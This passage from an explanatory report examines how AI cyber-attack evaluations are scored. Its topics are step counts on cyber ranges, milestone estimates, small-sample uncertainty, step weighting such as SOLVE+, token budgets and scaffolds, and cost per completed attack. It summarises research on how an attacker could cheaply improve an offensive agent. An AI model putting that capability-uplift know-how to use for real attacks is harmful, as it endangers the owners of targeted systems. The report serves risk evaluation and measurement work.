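| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

Each column has a different leader. OpenAI o1-preview answered nearly half the questions but solved only 4 of the 40 tasks without them, so it had many of the skills but could rarely combine them. Small differences mean little, because one task changes a score by 2.5 percentage points and each model had a single attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved one fewer task with the questions than without them.

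The other method comes from Phuong and colleagues (2024), who tested AI agents on dangerous tasks such as setting up their own infrastructure. They divided a task into milestones and started the agent at the beginning of each one, with all the earlier work already done. They ran it ten times from each start, according to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026). Multiplying the milestones' success rates, as with p₁ to pₙ, estimates the chance of completing the whole task.

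If the agent still couldn't pass a milestone, a human expert assisted it. For each action, the model produced several possible continuations, sorted from most to least probable, and the expert chose the first one that looked likely to make progress. The researchers measured this help in bits, a unit of information. Choosing the option in position i counted as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, so the top option counted as 1 bit and the third as about 3.6. An agent that needed few bits was presumably close to passing the milestone by itself.

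Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten multi-step tasks that used a terminal, Python code and logic puzzles. They ran each task 100 times from beginning to end and took 100 samples at each milestone, mostly with GPT-4o. When they counted a full run as successful only if the agent submitted every milestone in the planned order, the milestone estimates matched the real success rates for nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with the right final answer as successful, the estimates were too low, because agents were solving the tasks in ways the milestones didn't allow for. For seven tasks, the real rate was outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval.

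The expert method did worse. Its estimates had little relation to the real success rates and were always too low. One reason is that the formula assigns even the top option a probability of only 1/2. If an expert accepts the model's first suggestion ten times in a row, the estimated chance of success is about 1 in 1,000, even if every suggestion would have worked.

A prepared start can also give different results from the state an agent would have reached on its own. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that success rates from separate starts can mislead if one factor affects every step of a run. For example, an agent might choose a good plan in half its runs and pass both steps of a short task, but choose a bad plan in the other half and fail both. Each step tested separately would then have a 50% success rate. Multiplying these rates suggests that the agent will finish 25% of full runs,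 when it actually finishes 50%.

Help is still the only way to test a model on steps that no unaided run reaches. For example, it can show whether a model that stalls at step 5 would also have failed at step 20. But if evaluators add helped steps to an unaided average, the result measures neither unaided nor helped performance.

### AISI's result for Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's first result for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones was an average of 22 steps over ten runs, three of which finished. If each of the three finished runs scored the full 32, they account for 96 of the 220 total steps, which leaves 124 for the other seven runs, or about 17.7 each. If the published 22 is rounded, those seven could have averaged anything from 17.0 to 18.4.

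So 22 steps is not a typical run. Three runs were well above it, and the rest averaged more than four steps below it.

The three finished runs also account for most of Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, the second-best model in that test. AISI found that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, six fewer than Mythos Preview. If the three finished runs had stopped at the average of the others, Mythos Preview would have scored 17.7 and led by less than two steps. This doesn't mean the two models were otherwise equal, because the calculation lowers Mythos Preview's three best runs and leaves all of Opus 4.6's unchanged.

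If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent would have to pass each with probability 0.976 to average 22 steps. It would then finish 46% of its runs, and the unfinished ones would average about 13.5 steps. Mythos Preview finished a smaller share of its runs, but its unfinished runs got further. A path with a single hard step fits better. If an agent always passes every step except step 19, and passes that one 30% of the time, it averages 22.2 steps and its failed runs all end at 18. This is only one possible explanation, and the equal-difficulty model isn't ruled out, since it would produce three or fewer finishes in ten runs about a quarter of the time.

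The average and the number of finished runs also don't determine how the seven were distributed. Both of the following invented sets of runs fit AISI's numbers.

| | Steps completed in each run | Average | Median | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 17, 17, 18, 18, 18, 18, 18, 32, 32, 32 | 22 | 18 | 3 of 10 |
| Split | 8, 8, 8, 8, 30, 31, 31, 32, 32, 32 | 22 | 30.5 | 3 of 10 |

The median is the middle value of the runs. In the clustered set, one obstacle after step 18 stops most runs. In the split set, the agent either fails early or nearly finishes, and a little more time might double the number of finished attacks. Someone judging how much to worry about the next version of the model would want to know which pattern the runs are closer to.

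### The average, the completion rate and the best run

The average is most useful for comparing models when none of them finishes. Before Mythos Preview, no model AISI had tested on The Last Ones had completed it, but the average still showed that some got much further than others. The average is less useful for judging how likely an attack is to succeed, because a run that ends at step 31 without reaching the protected database adds almost as much to it as a run that reaches the database.

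The end-to-end completion rate, which was 3 in 10 for Mythos Preview, estimates the chance that one attempt succeeds. An attacker may be able to try more than once, though. If each run finishes with probability 0.3 and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five finishes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

How quickly the risk grows with more attempts also depends on how much progress the attacker loses after each failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues illustrate this with one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, which had four milestones. Two of Google's Gemini models failed all ten runs at every milestone. The researchers calculated how many tries at single milestones an agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. The limit is 185 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has already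 passed. Both figures assume that the prepared starts did not make the milestones harder than they would be in a real attempt. On a cyber range, an agent usually keeps its progress within a run and loses all of it when the next run begins. A real attacker who kept a stolen password from one attempt to the next would be more likely to succeed than the range's completion rate suggests.

The best run shows whether a model can finish at all with the tools and tokens it had. Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 score the same on this measure, even though Kimi K3 finished only one of its ten runs.

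The best result also depends on the number of runs. A model that finishes 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one finish in ten runs and a 64% chance in twenty. Zhang and colleagues saw this effect on Cybench. With one attempt per task, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks without help and answered 28.7% of the subtask questions. With the best of three attempts, it solved 17.5% and answered 40.1%. Comparing one model's best run with another model's average is therefore misleading. In a later chart of The Last Ones, reproduced by The Decoder, AISI drew the best attempts as dashed lines, separate from the averages.

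None of these numbers shows where the failed runs ended. To show that, evaluators have to publish every run's step count, which takes one line of text for ten runs. Readers can then work out the average, median, completion rate and best run, and see whether the failures cluster at one point.

### How uncertain is a result from ten runs?

Ten runs are a small sample, and another ten with the same model would probably give a different result. If three of the ten runs finish, the exact 95% confidence interval for the completion rate is about 7% to 65%. The lower end is the rate at which three or more of ten runs would finish only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would finish only 2.5% of the time.

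That is a very wide range. An attacker who makes five independent attempts has about a 30% chance of at least one success if the success rate is 7%, and is almost certain to succeed at least once if it is 65%. The calculation behind the range also assumes that the runs are independent and share one underlying rate, so it accounts only for random variation between runs, not for the effects of a different scaffold, prompt or network.

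A result of zero is uncertain too, since the interval for 0 of 10 goes up to 31%. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs and Mythos Preview finished three of ten, but if the two models had the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The averages, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, are further evidence that Mythos Preview is better, but it is hard to say how strong without the individual runs. The later Mythos Preview checkpoint finished 6 of 10, and its interval of 26% to 88% still overlaps with the earlier checkpoint's.

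In AISI's April chart, the shaded band around each average line shows the lowest and highest step counts among the runs at each token budget. It is not a confidence interval. Adding runs usually narrows a confidence interval, because evaluators learn more about the true average, but it can only widen this band or leave it unchanged, because each new run may be the best or worst so far. A model with five runs may therefore have a narrower band than a model with ten, even though its average is less certain. Two bands can also overlap because of one unlucky run, so an overlap doesn't mean the models are equally good.

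Calculating an interval for the average requires the step count from each run. The usual method estimates how much the runs vary and divides by the square root of the number of runs. It gives a 95% interval of about 17 to 27 steps for the clustered set of invented runs, and about 13 to 31 for the split set, which has the same average.

Even these intervals are rough. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, notes that averages with standard errors assume large samples and values that roughly follow a bell curve. Ten runs on a range are a small sample, and their scores often split into a group of failures and a group at exactly 32. Pilditch, who works at AISI, prefers Bayesian methods, which start from a rough assumption about the likely scores and update it with each result. These methods work with small samples, but the starting assumption affects the estimate more when there are few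 runs.

### Choosing the number of runs

More runs would reduce the uncertainty, but evaluators would need around 80 to measure a completion rate of about 30% to within 10 percentage points either way. AISI put the cost of a full-length run with Opus 4.6 at $85, so 80 runs of one model on one range would cost about $6,800.

Evaluators should also decide before they see any results when they will stop adding runs. Suppose a model finishes 30% of its runs, and a team stops after the first finish. The team reports 100% if that happens in run 1 and 25% if it happens in run 4. Across many such tests, the reported rate would average about 52%. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance, or by using a stopping rule that doesn't depend on whether the results look good.

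AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that applies a rule of this kind. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool tracks a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, as results come in. It stops testing part of an evaluation when the interval is narrow enough or when new results barely change its width. If neither happens, testing continues to the planned number of trials.

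A tool that stops after a series of failures could miss a rare success. To reduce this risk, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is when the estimated success rate is below 1%, so it collects more data before stopping. Evaluators can try optstop before relying on it by applying it to a finished evaluation, or by running a new one in full while optstop records where it would have stopped.

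Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, with pass-or-fail scores, ratings and continuous scores. Each setting had about 200 questions or writing tasks, each attempted ten times. The tool would have cut the number of trials by between 57% and 97%, and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. No setting had a success rate low enough to trigger the safeguard for rare successes, which Pilditch tested separately.

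These were large sets of short tasks, whereas a cyber range is a single long task. Pilditch used a target interval 5 percentage points wide, which would take almost 1,600 runs to reach at a completion rate near 30%, so the precision rule would never apply with ten planned runs. Evaluators could choose a wider target or give optstop the fraction of steps completed, since it accepts continuous scores and usually needs fewer trials for them. For now, optstop would probably save more tokens on AISI's 96 narrow tasks, and evaluators could use those tokens for extra runs at the ranges.

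## Should every step count the same?

A plain count adds one for each completed step, whether an expert would need five minutes or a whole day to do it. Averaging over more runs makes the score more precise but doesn't change this equal weighting. Evaluators could instead give some steps more weight than others, or publish a separate result for each step.

### How splitting a step changes the score

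Suppose a range has ten steps, and an agent completes the first four and then gets stuck. Its score is 4 of 10, or 40%. If the designers split the easy first step into three smaller steps, the same run scores 6 of 12, or 50%. If they split the last step into three instead, it scores 4 of 12, or 33%.

Splitting a step into several can change which model has the higher average, even though it can't change which of two runs got further along a strict chain. Suppose model A stops after step 5 in every run, while model B stops after step 1 in half its runs and after step 8 in the other half. A averages 5 steps and B averages 4.5. If the designers split step 7 into three, A still averages 5, but B's better runs now count as 10 steps, which raises its average to 5.5 and puts it ahead of A.

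### Weighting steps by human time

One way to reduce this problem is to weight each step by the time a human expert would need for it. The score is then the expert time for the completed steps divided by the expert time for the whole path.

In a hypothetical range with ten steps, the eighth step takes eight hours and the other nine take half an hour each, so the whole path takes 12.5 hours.

| Steps completed | Share of the steps | Share of the expert time |
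|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 16% |
| 7 | 70% | 28% |
| 8 | 80% | 92% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

An agent that completes seven steps has finished most of the steps but only 28% of the expert's work. Time weights also reverse the ranking of models A and B. On the original ten steps, A scored 50% and B scored 45%. Weighted by time, A scores 20% and B scores 48%, because half of B's runs complete the eight-hour step.

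With time weights, splitting an easy step no longer inflates the score. If designers divide a half-hour step into three ten-minute steps, an agent that completes all three still gets credit for half an hour. But long steps become a bigger problem, because an agent one action away from finishing the eight-hour step still scores 28%. Designers who use time weights therefore have a good reason to divide the longest steps into parts they can check separately.

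Steps can also be weighted with points, which can reflect how important a task is and not just how many hours it takes. *Assessment Integration*, guidance on training exercises from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, suggests 100 points for collecting evidence, 150 for classifying a threat and 200 for limiting the damage. A trainee who finishes only the first two tasks earns at most 250 of 450 points, or 56%, whereas counting the tasks equally would give 67%.

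### How reliable are human times?

A time-weighted score needs a time for every step, but AISI's 20-hour estimate for The Last Ones is for the whole attack. AISI also has few human timings for its longest narrow tasks. If the longest steps in a range had similarly few timings, time weighting would be hard to do well, because those steps affect the score most.

In the invented range, an error in one step's time estimate can change the score a lot. If the eighth step really takes four hours, the agent that completed seven steps scores 41% instead of 28%. If it takes 16 hours, the agent scores 17%. An error that changes every step's time by the same factor, such as timing people who are all twice as slow as a typical expert, doesn't affect the score.

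Even an accurate time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* lists several problems with the common practice of measuring how long the first team in a hacking contest takes to solve a challenge. Teams choose which challenges to try first, partly by how many points they are worth, and they work in different time zones. Some of the time may be spent waiting for a slow calculation to finish. Contests also attract teams of different skill, so times from different contests may not be comparable. Researchers who pay experts to work on one step at a time can avoid some of these problems, but if nobody finishes a step, they still don't know how long it takes.

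The larger difficulty with weighting steps by human completion time is that, as AISI notes, AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. A step that requires reading thousands of log entries could take a person four hours and a model a few minutes, but the model would get four hours' credit for it. AISI still prefers human timings because it considers them more objective than the alternatives.

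### Judging difficulty with SOLVE+

Irregular's method relies on expert judgment, so it doesn't require timing anyone. Its original system, SOLVE, rates the difficulty of single challenges that involve finding and exploiting a software flaw. *Introducing SOLVE+* presents SOLVE+ as an early version of a system that extends these ratings to whole scenarios. The designers rate each scenario once, before any model attempts it, so a SOLVE+ score describes the scenario's difficulty, not a model's performance.

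The ratings cover six capabilities:

- **Vulnerability research:** finding flaws in code.
- **Exploit development:** turning a flaw into a working attack.
- **Intelligence gathering and reconnaissance:** finding information about the target and putting it to use.
- **Operational security:** avoiding detection.
- **Social engineering:** deceiving people.
- **Planning, orchestration and operational diversity:** keeping a long operation together and combining different tools and skills.

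Irregular chose them after reviewing documented attacks. It left out general programming, which other benchmarks cover, and anything that requires being physically near the target.

The designers divide the scenario into steps. Irregular recommends that each step centre on one main skill, such as reconnaissance or exploit development, which gives the designers a rough rule for where one step ends and the next begins. They then rate each step from 0 to 10 on every capability except planning.

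Each capability has several parts, 21 in all, and a guide explains what each part's scores mean. One part of reconnaissance, for example, is how widely the attacker has to search. A 0 means the task supplies the target's details, a 3 means the attacker has to check a few related sources in one environment, and a 7 means each discovery opens up new areas to explore. A weighted average of the parts gives the capability's score.

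If c₁ to c₅ are a step's scores on the five capabilities, then

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4).

Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses raising e to a power. A capability that the step doesn't require has a score of 0 and contributes e^0, which is 1. Subtracting 4 means a step requiring only one capability gets that capability's score.

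Suppose a step scores 3.0 on exploit development, 1.9 on operational security and 0 on the other three capabilities. Raising e to each score gives 20.09, 6.69, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 29.77. Subtracting 4 leaves 25.77, and the natural logarithm of that is 3.2, the same result Irregular gives. Adding the two scores would give 4.9, and averaging all five would give about 1.0. Irregular's formula keeps the result close to the highest score because it treats each extra point as multiplying the difficulty. Two capabilities that both score 3.0 combine to only 3.7.

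The same formula combines the steps into a scenario. If s₁ to sₙ are the scores of n steps and o is the planning score, then

SOLVE+ score = o/5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1)).

Planning applies to the whole operation, so Irregular scores it once and adds it at the end. Irregular divides the planning score by 5, which limits it to two points, and describes this weighting as its current best estimate based on its data.

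#### The APT29 example

Irregular demonstrates the system on a ten-step espionage operation. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, based the operation on public reports about APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The two hardest steps are step 7, which scores 3.0 and involves collecting data from the first computer and copying it out, and step 8, which scores 3.4 and involves moving to a second computer. Step 9, collecting data again on the second computer, scores only 0.8, and most of that comes from the need to avoid detection. The planning score is 4.2 and the total is 5.4.

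Planning contributes 4.2/5, or 0.84 points, so the ten steps together contribute about 4.56. If the seven steps without a quoted score were equally hard, solving the formula for their scores would give about 2.0 each.

On Irregular's scale, a newcomer to security research can solve anything below 4, and a score from 4 to 6.9 requires an experienced researcher. Every step in the APT29 scenario is therefore easy, but the scenario as a whole is medium. Most of the increase in difficulty comes from adding up the steps, and some comes from planning.

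This depends on a debatable assumption about how easy steps add up. By the same formula, 32 steps that each score 2.0 combine to 5.3 before planning, the same as a single step that scores 5.3. But someone with basic skills and plenty of patience might complete all 32 easy steps and make no progress on the hard one.

Splitting a step changes the total less than it changes a plain count, at least for easy steps. If the designers counted step 9 as three steps of 0.8 each, the APT29 total would rise by about 0.03. Counting step 8 as two steps of 3.4 each would raise it by about 0.3.

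Evaluators could also use the step scores to weight a model's results, although Irregular doesn't propose this. If a step with score s had the weight e^s − 1, the amount it adds inside the scenario formula, steps 7 and 8 would carry about half the total weight, compared with 20% in a plain count.

#### How subjective are the scores?

Irregular acknowledges that the scale is subjective. It tries to limit disagreement by dividing the capabilities into small parts, describing what the scores mean and having colleagues review the ratings before it uses a new scenario. In its discussion of the original SOLVE, Irregular says that different experts may give the same challenge different scores, and that a rater needs to know the intended solution in detail. Like human times, the scores have the weakness that they describe difficulty for people.

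Some evidence suggests that the original SOLVE ratings work. Irregular rated 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian hacking contest with 2,073 registered teams, and compared the ratings with the results. On logarithmic scales, the ratings explained about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge and 72% of the variation in how soon the first team solved it. The two contest measures agreed with each other only to about 88%, so the ratings did fairly well. But 16 challenges is a small sample, and none tested the newer parts of SOLVE+, such as how much difficulty planning adds to a long operation.

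Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, the shorter notice that preceded the full description of the same title, warns that the single total score "may be misleading" and recommends looking at the individual capabilities. Two scenarios can have the same total but require very different skills.

### Steps the agent never reaches

Weighting steps doesn't give evaluators any information about steps that an agent never attempts. In the first Cooling Tower result, for example, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview got stuck among the ordinary computers in this seven-step range, so the result was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

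Suppose the first four of the seven steps involve ordinary computers and the last three involve industrial equipment. A model that gets stuck on step 4 scores 3 of 7, or 43%, whether it would have passed all the industrial steps or none of them. The designers might decide that the industrial steps matter most, give them 80% of the weight, and split the rest evenly among the first four. The model's score would then fall to 15%, which looks like stronger evidence of poor industrial skills even though the model hasn't attempted an industrial step.

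The same version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones, so it could carry out a long attack on ordinary computers. Weak IT skills alone therefore don't explain the result either, and the difficulty may have been particular to Cooling Tower.

A newer checkpoint later completed Cooling Tower, but that doesn't reveal whether the first one could have handled the industrial steps.

### The plain count or a profile by step?

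Anyone can check the plain count. Readers don't have to accept an estimate of how long each step takes or how hard it is, and evaluators can't adjust the weights after seeing which model benefits from them. The count is also easy to explain to ministers and journalists who may never read the details of the range.

For many comparisons the weights wouldn't matter anyway. Let qᵢ be the share of all runs that complete step i, and let wᵢ be the weight of that step. The weighted average score is

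(w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

A plain count gives every step a weight of 1. If one model completes every step at least as often as another, it can't score lower under any choice of weights, because no weight is negative. The weights can change which model ranks higher only when each model does better on some of the steps. They matter far more when someone uses the score to describe how much of an attack a model can carry out, because 70% of the steps may be 28% of the work.

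A profile by step is the list of all the shares from q₁ to qₙ. For models A and B on the original ten steps, it looks like this:

| Model | Step 1 | Steps 2–5 | Steps 6–8 | Steps 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The profile shows that A is more reliable on the early steps and that only B gets past step 5. The averages of 5 and 4.5 are too similar to show these differences. Readers can also calculate the plain average from the profile, or apply their own weights if they disagree with the designers' choices.

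A profile is also more useful for estimating risk. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine cyber-risk models that divide attacks into steps and estimate how AI changes factors such as the number of attackers and their chance of success. A researcher could compare a range's profile with the steps in one of these risk models, whereas an average of 22 steps doesn't show which parts of an attack have become easier. Irregular suggests a related use for its difficulty scores. If an AI model completes a step that its user couldn't have managed alone, the difference between what the model and the user can do is the help the model provides, and the profile shows where in the attack that help is greatest.

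Profiles still depend on how the designers divided the path into steps, and the results for individual steps are noisy. If five of ten runs complete a step, the 95% confidence interval for the true completion rate is about 19% to 81%. A reader who compares models on 32 steps will probably find some differences that are due only to chance. Profiles are also hard to show on a chart that compares a dozen models over time, so evaluators will probably keep using the average as their headline result.

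Evaluators could publish the step-by-step profile along with a score, as Irregular does with its difficulty scores, and they should distinguish between steps that an agent failed and steps it never reached. In the table, model A failed step 6 in every run and never reached step 7, but both count as 0%. If AISI had published a profile of its first Cooling Tower result with unreached steps marked "not attempted", readers could have seen immediately that the test hadn't measured Mythos Preview's industrial skills.

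## How much does the score depend on the token budget and the agent software?

Two evaluators can test the same model on the same range, count steps the same way, and still get different scores because one allowed more tokens or used a better scaffold. Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a model uses while working on a task. On a range, researchers usually measure it in tokens.

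### Reading a curve of steps against tokens

Researchers often plot the average number of steps completed against the token budget, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. The distance from 1 million to 10 million tokens is then the same as from 10 million to 100 million, because both are tenfold increases.

Suppose a model averages 6 steps at 1 million tokens, 12 at 10 million and 18 at 100 million. Going from 6 to 12 steps takes 9 million more tokens, and going from 12 to 18 takes another 90 million. The curve would flatten sharply on an ordinary token axis, but on a logarithmic axis it is a straight line, which looks like steady progress.

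Two models can have the same score at one budget and very different scores at another. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. An evaluation that stopped both models at step 11 would have given them the same score.

If a run uses up its budget after 17 steps, the result is censored in the statistical sense, meaning that evaluators know only that the agent hadn't completed step 18 by then. The agent may have been one command away from completing it, or it may have made no progress for the last 50 million tokens.

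The slope at the end of the curve gives some idea of which is more likely. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, calculate it from the score y at the token cap and at half the cap:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2).

The gain g is the increase in score per tenfold increase in tokens, and a curve counts as flat if g is below 1 percentage point. The score on The Last Ones is the share of its 32 steps completed, with a cap of 100 million tokens. Three of five models were still improving at the cap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint at a high one.

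The researchers report five runs per model. One more step in one run would raise the average by 0.6 percentage points, enough to put g above 1. A flat curve therefore means no run completed another step between 50 and 100 million tokens. That is reasonable evidence that a somewhat larger budget wouldn't have helped, but five runs can easily miss a rare late success. In April, AISI found that the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens.

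### AISI's and Irregular's studies

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular each tested models on some of their private cyber tasks with much larger budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes the results. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one cycle of the model acting and reading the result. They compared models released in November 2025 with older ones.

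Both groups of models did better with more tokens, but the newer ones gained more. Older models had often levelled off early because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a failure, so they mostly used extra tokens to make more of the same mistakes. The newer models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

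AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the results form a roughly straight line when the budget is plotted on a logarithmic axis. The study had too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely, and it couldn't separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. But both groups of models used the same type of scaffold, so the scaffold alone doesn't explain the difference between them.

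In later work that also covered The Last Ones, AISI reported that no model it tested could complete the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, every tested model, including Mythos Preview, would have had an end-to-end completion rate of zero. A more efficient model might finish with fewer than 30 million tokens.

One would expect a 20-hour task to need a large minimum number of tokens. AISI compared human completion times with the fewest tokens any agent had needed on 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. Tokens grow with human time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so doubling the human time multiplies the tokens needed by about 1.6 to 2.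 A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

The token cap also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI estimates the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate involves some extrapolation because it is longer than any narrow task in the set. Across the past year's models, the trend in this length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

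To find out where the newer models' advantage comes from, McFadyen and colleagues looked at which tasks each model could solve in at least two of five runs. On AISI's CTF tasks, newer models solved more tasks, solved them more reliably, and used fewer tokens on those they solved. The gains in tasks solved and reliability were largest on hard tasks. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

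### Memory, submissions and tools

The scaffold determines how much useful work an agent does with its tokens. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. It usually rereads the run's history before each action, and that text counts toward the budget every time. If the history is 100,000 tokens long, an agent with a budget of 100 million tokens can take only about 1,000 actions.

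Context compaction replaces the earlier turns of an agent's history with a summary. In McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold, the model writes this summary when the text exceeds 130,000 tokens. The agent can then work for longer than its context window would otherwise allow, and each action uses fewer tokens. But if the summary leaves out a password that the agent will need ten steps later, the agent has to find it again or gets stuck. The same model can therefore get a different score depending on how the software is set up.

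Scores also depend on whether evaluators let a model try again after a wrong answer, and whether they tell it the answer was wrong. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run on five benchmarks in software, maths, medicine and general knowledge, which raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points over the first submission. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and only 9 when it wasn't. The researchers didn't make this comparison on the cyber tests, where agents always learned whether they had finished. On a range, agents also get feedback from the network itself, because a login either works or fails.

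A fixed number of tokens can go into one long run or several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the tokens into ten runs and counting a task as solved if any run solved it raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. On TerminalBench, a set of longer command-line tasks, the same change raised the rate only from 66% to 72%. On The Last Ones, splitting 100 million tokens into ten runs would have left each with 10 million, too few for any model in AISI's tests to finish.

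Tools and time limits can block progress regardless of which model is being tested. If the agent software stops every command after five minutes, and one step requires a ten-minute search of the network, every model may stall at that step. A larger token budget would then not raise the score.

### What an attacker could change

An attacker can use different agent software from the evaluators. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker could improve an agent with a little computing power and no help from people or stronger models. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 36 tasks from a hacking contest for high school students. Before any improvements, the agent solved 58% of the tasks when given one attempt of up to 20 actions at each.

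They tried five changes:

- running the agent again after a failure;
- allowing more actions in each run;
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failed run;
- training the model on its own successful runs;
- having the model redesign the scaffold's workflow.

The best of these was rewriting the instructions, which left the model itself unchanged. With eight hours on one H100, a processor used for AI, it improved performance by more than 40% relative to the starting point. The computing time cost less than $36. Training, which does change the model, needed only 33 successful runs to improve results on tasks the model hadn't trained on.

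Some of these methods work only if the attacker can start again. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that return to their original state, such as a file on the attacker's own computer, from targets that keep the effects of earlier attempts, such as a website that locks an account after several failed logins. Against the second kind, an attacker may get only one try and has to improve the attack beforehand on a similar target. Evaluators reset a cyber range between runs, so ten runs are more like attacking ten identical networks once each than attacking one network ten times.

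The 40% figure can't be applied to The Last Ones, because it comes from short tasks and a model far weaker than those that finish the range. But it shows that a score from one plain scaffold may underestimate what the same model can do for a motivated user. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep raising the number of attempts and actions until the score stops improving, and publish evidence of the plateau.

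### Choosing a cap

A low token cap makes tests cheaper to run and models easier to compare. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token cap on the narrow tasks partly because, without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. But the cap can understate what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

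*CT0* (2026) argues for an even smaller budget. Its protocol for Cybench, the set of 40 CTF tasks divided into questions, allows one attempt, at most five actions and no extended reasoning. According to the paper, a score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". That is a good reason to state the budget, but not necessarily to make it small. A model with five actions has no chance to recover from a serious mistake, and recovery is one of the main skills a range is meant to test.

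A high token cap costs more and favours models that can use long runs well. That is appropriate when evaluators want to know what a well-funded attacker could do, because using a long run well is part of the ability they are trying to measure. Scores at low token budgets are more relevant if they are worried about someone with $20 to spend.

Evaluators can get scores for both a low and a high token budget from one set of runs by setting the high cap and recording how many tokens the agent has used when it completes each step. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) similarly rescores finished Cybench runs, counting any that spent more than $0.80 as failures. This works well if the agent would have acted the same way under the lower limit. An agent that knows it has 100 million tokens may begin with a slow, thorough search that it would skip if it had only 5 million.

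Short runs can also replace some long ones. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. The full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. But the method couldn't reliably predict which new tasks a new model would solve, often the results evaluators care about most. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking that more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks.

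The same token budget costs different amounts with different models. According to Crosley, AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token range run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, at $1.19, so the $85 for one Opus 4.6 run would pay for about 70 DeepSeek runs. METR (2026) points out that comparing agents with people also requires a common unit, such as dollars.

### The cost of a completed attack

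For an attacker who can try repeatedly, the price of one attempt is less important than the average price of a success:

cost per completed attack = cost per attempt / end-to-end completion rate.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. At 30% that is 3.3 attempts.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes this measure and calls it expected cost per success. In one of its challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average cost of $3.81 per run, so a success cost about $224. Many criminals could afford that, so a model with a low success rate is not necessarily harmless. In a harder challenge that involved moving between machines, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at an average cost of $40.18 per run, so a success cost about $965. The successful runs in that challenge cost only $7.15 on average, because they stopped at the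 goal while the failed runs continued to the limit.

The token budget also affects the cost per success. If the budget is very low, the agent rarely succeeds, so the total cost is divided among few successes. A very high budget also raises the cost per success because evaluators pay for long runs that continue after the agent has made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on hard tasks first fell and then rose as the budget grew. They suggest looking for the lowest point when choosing a budget.

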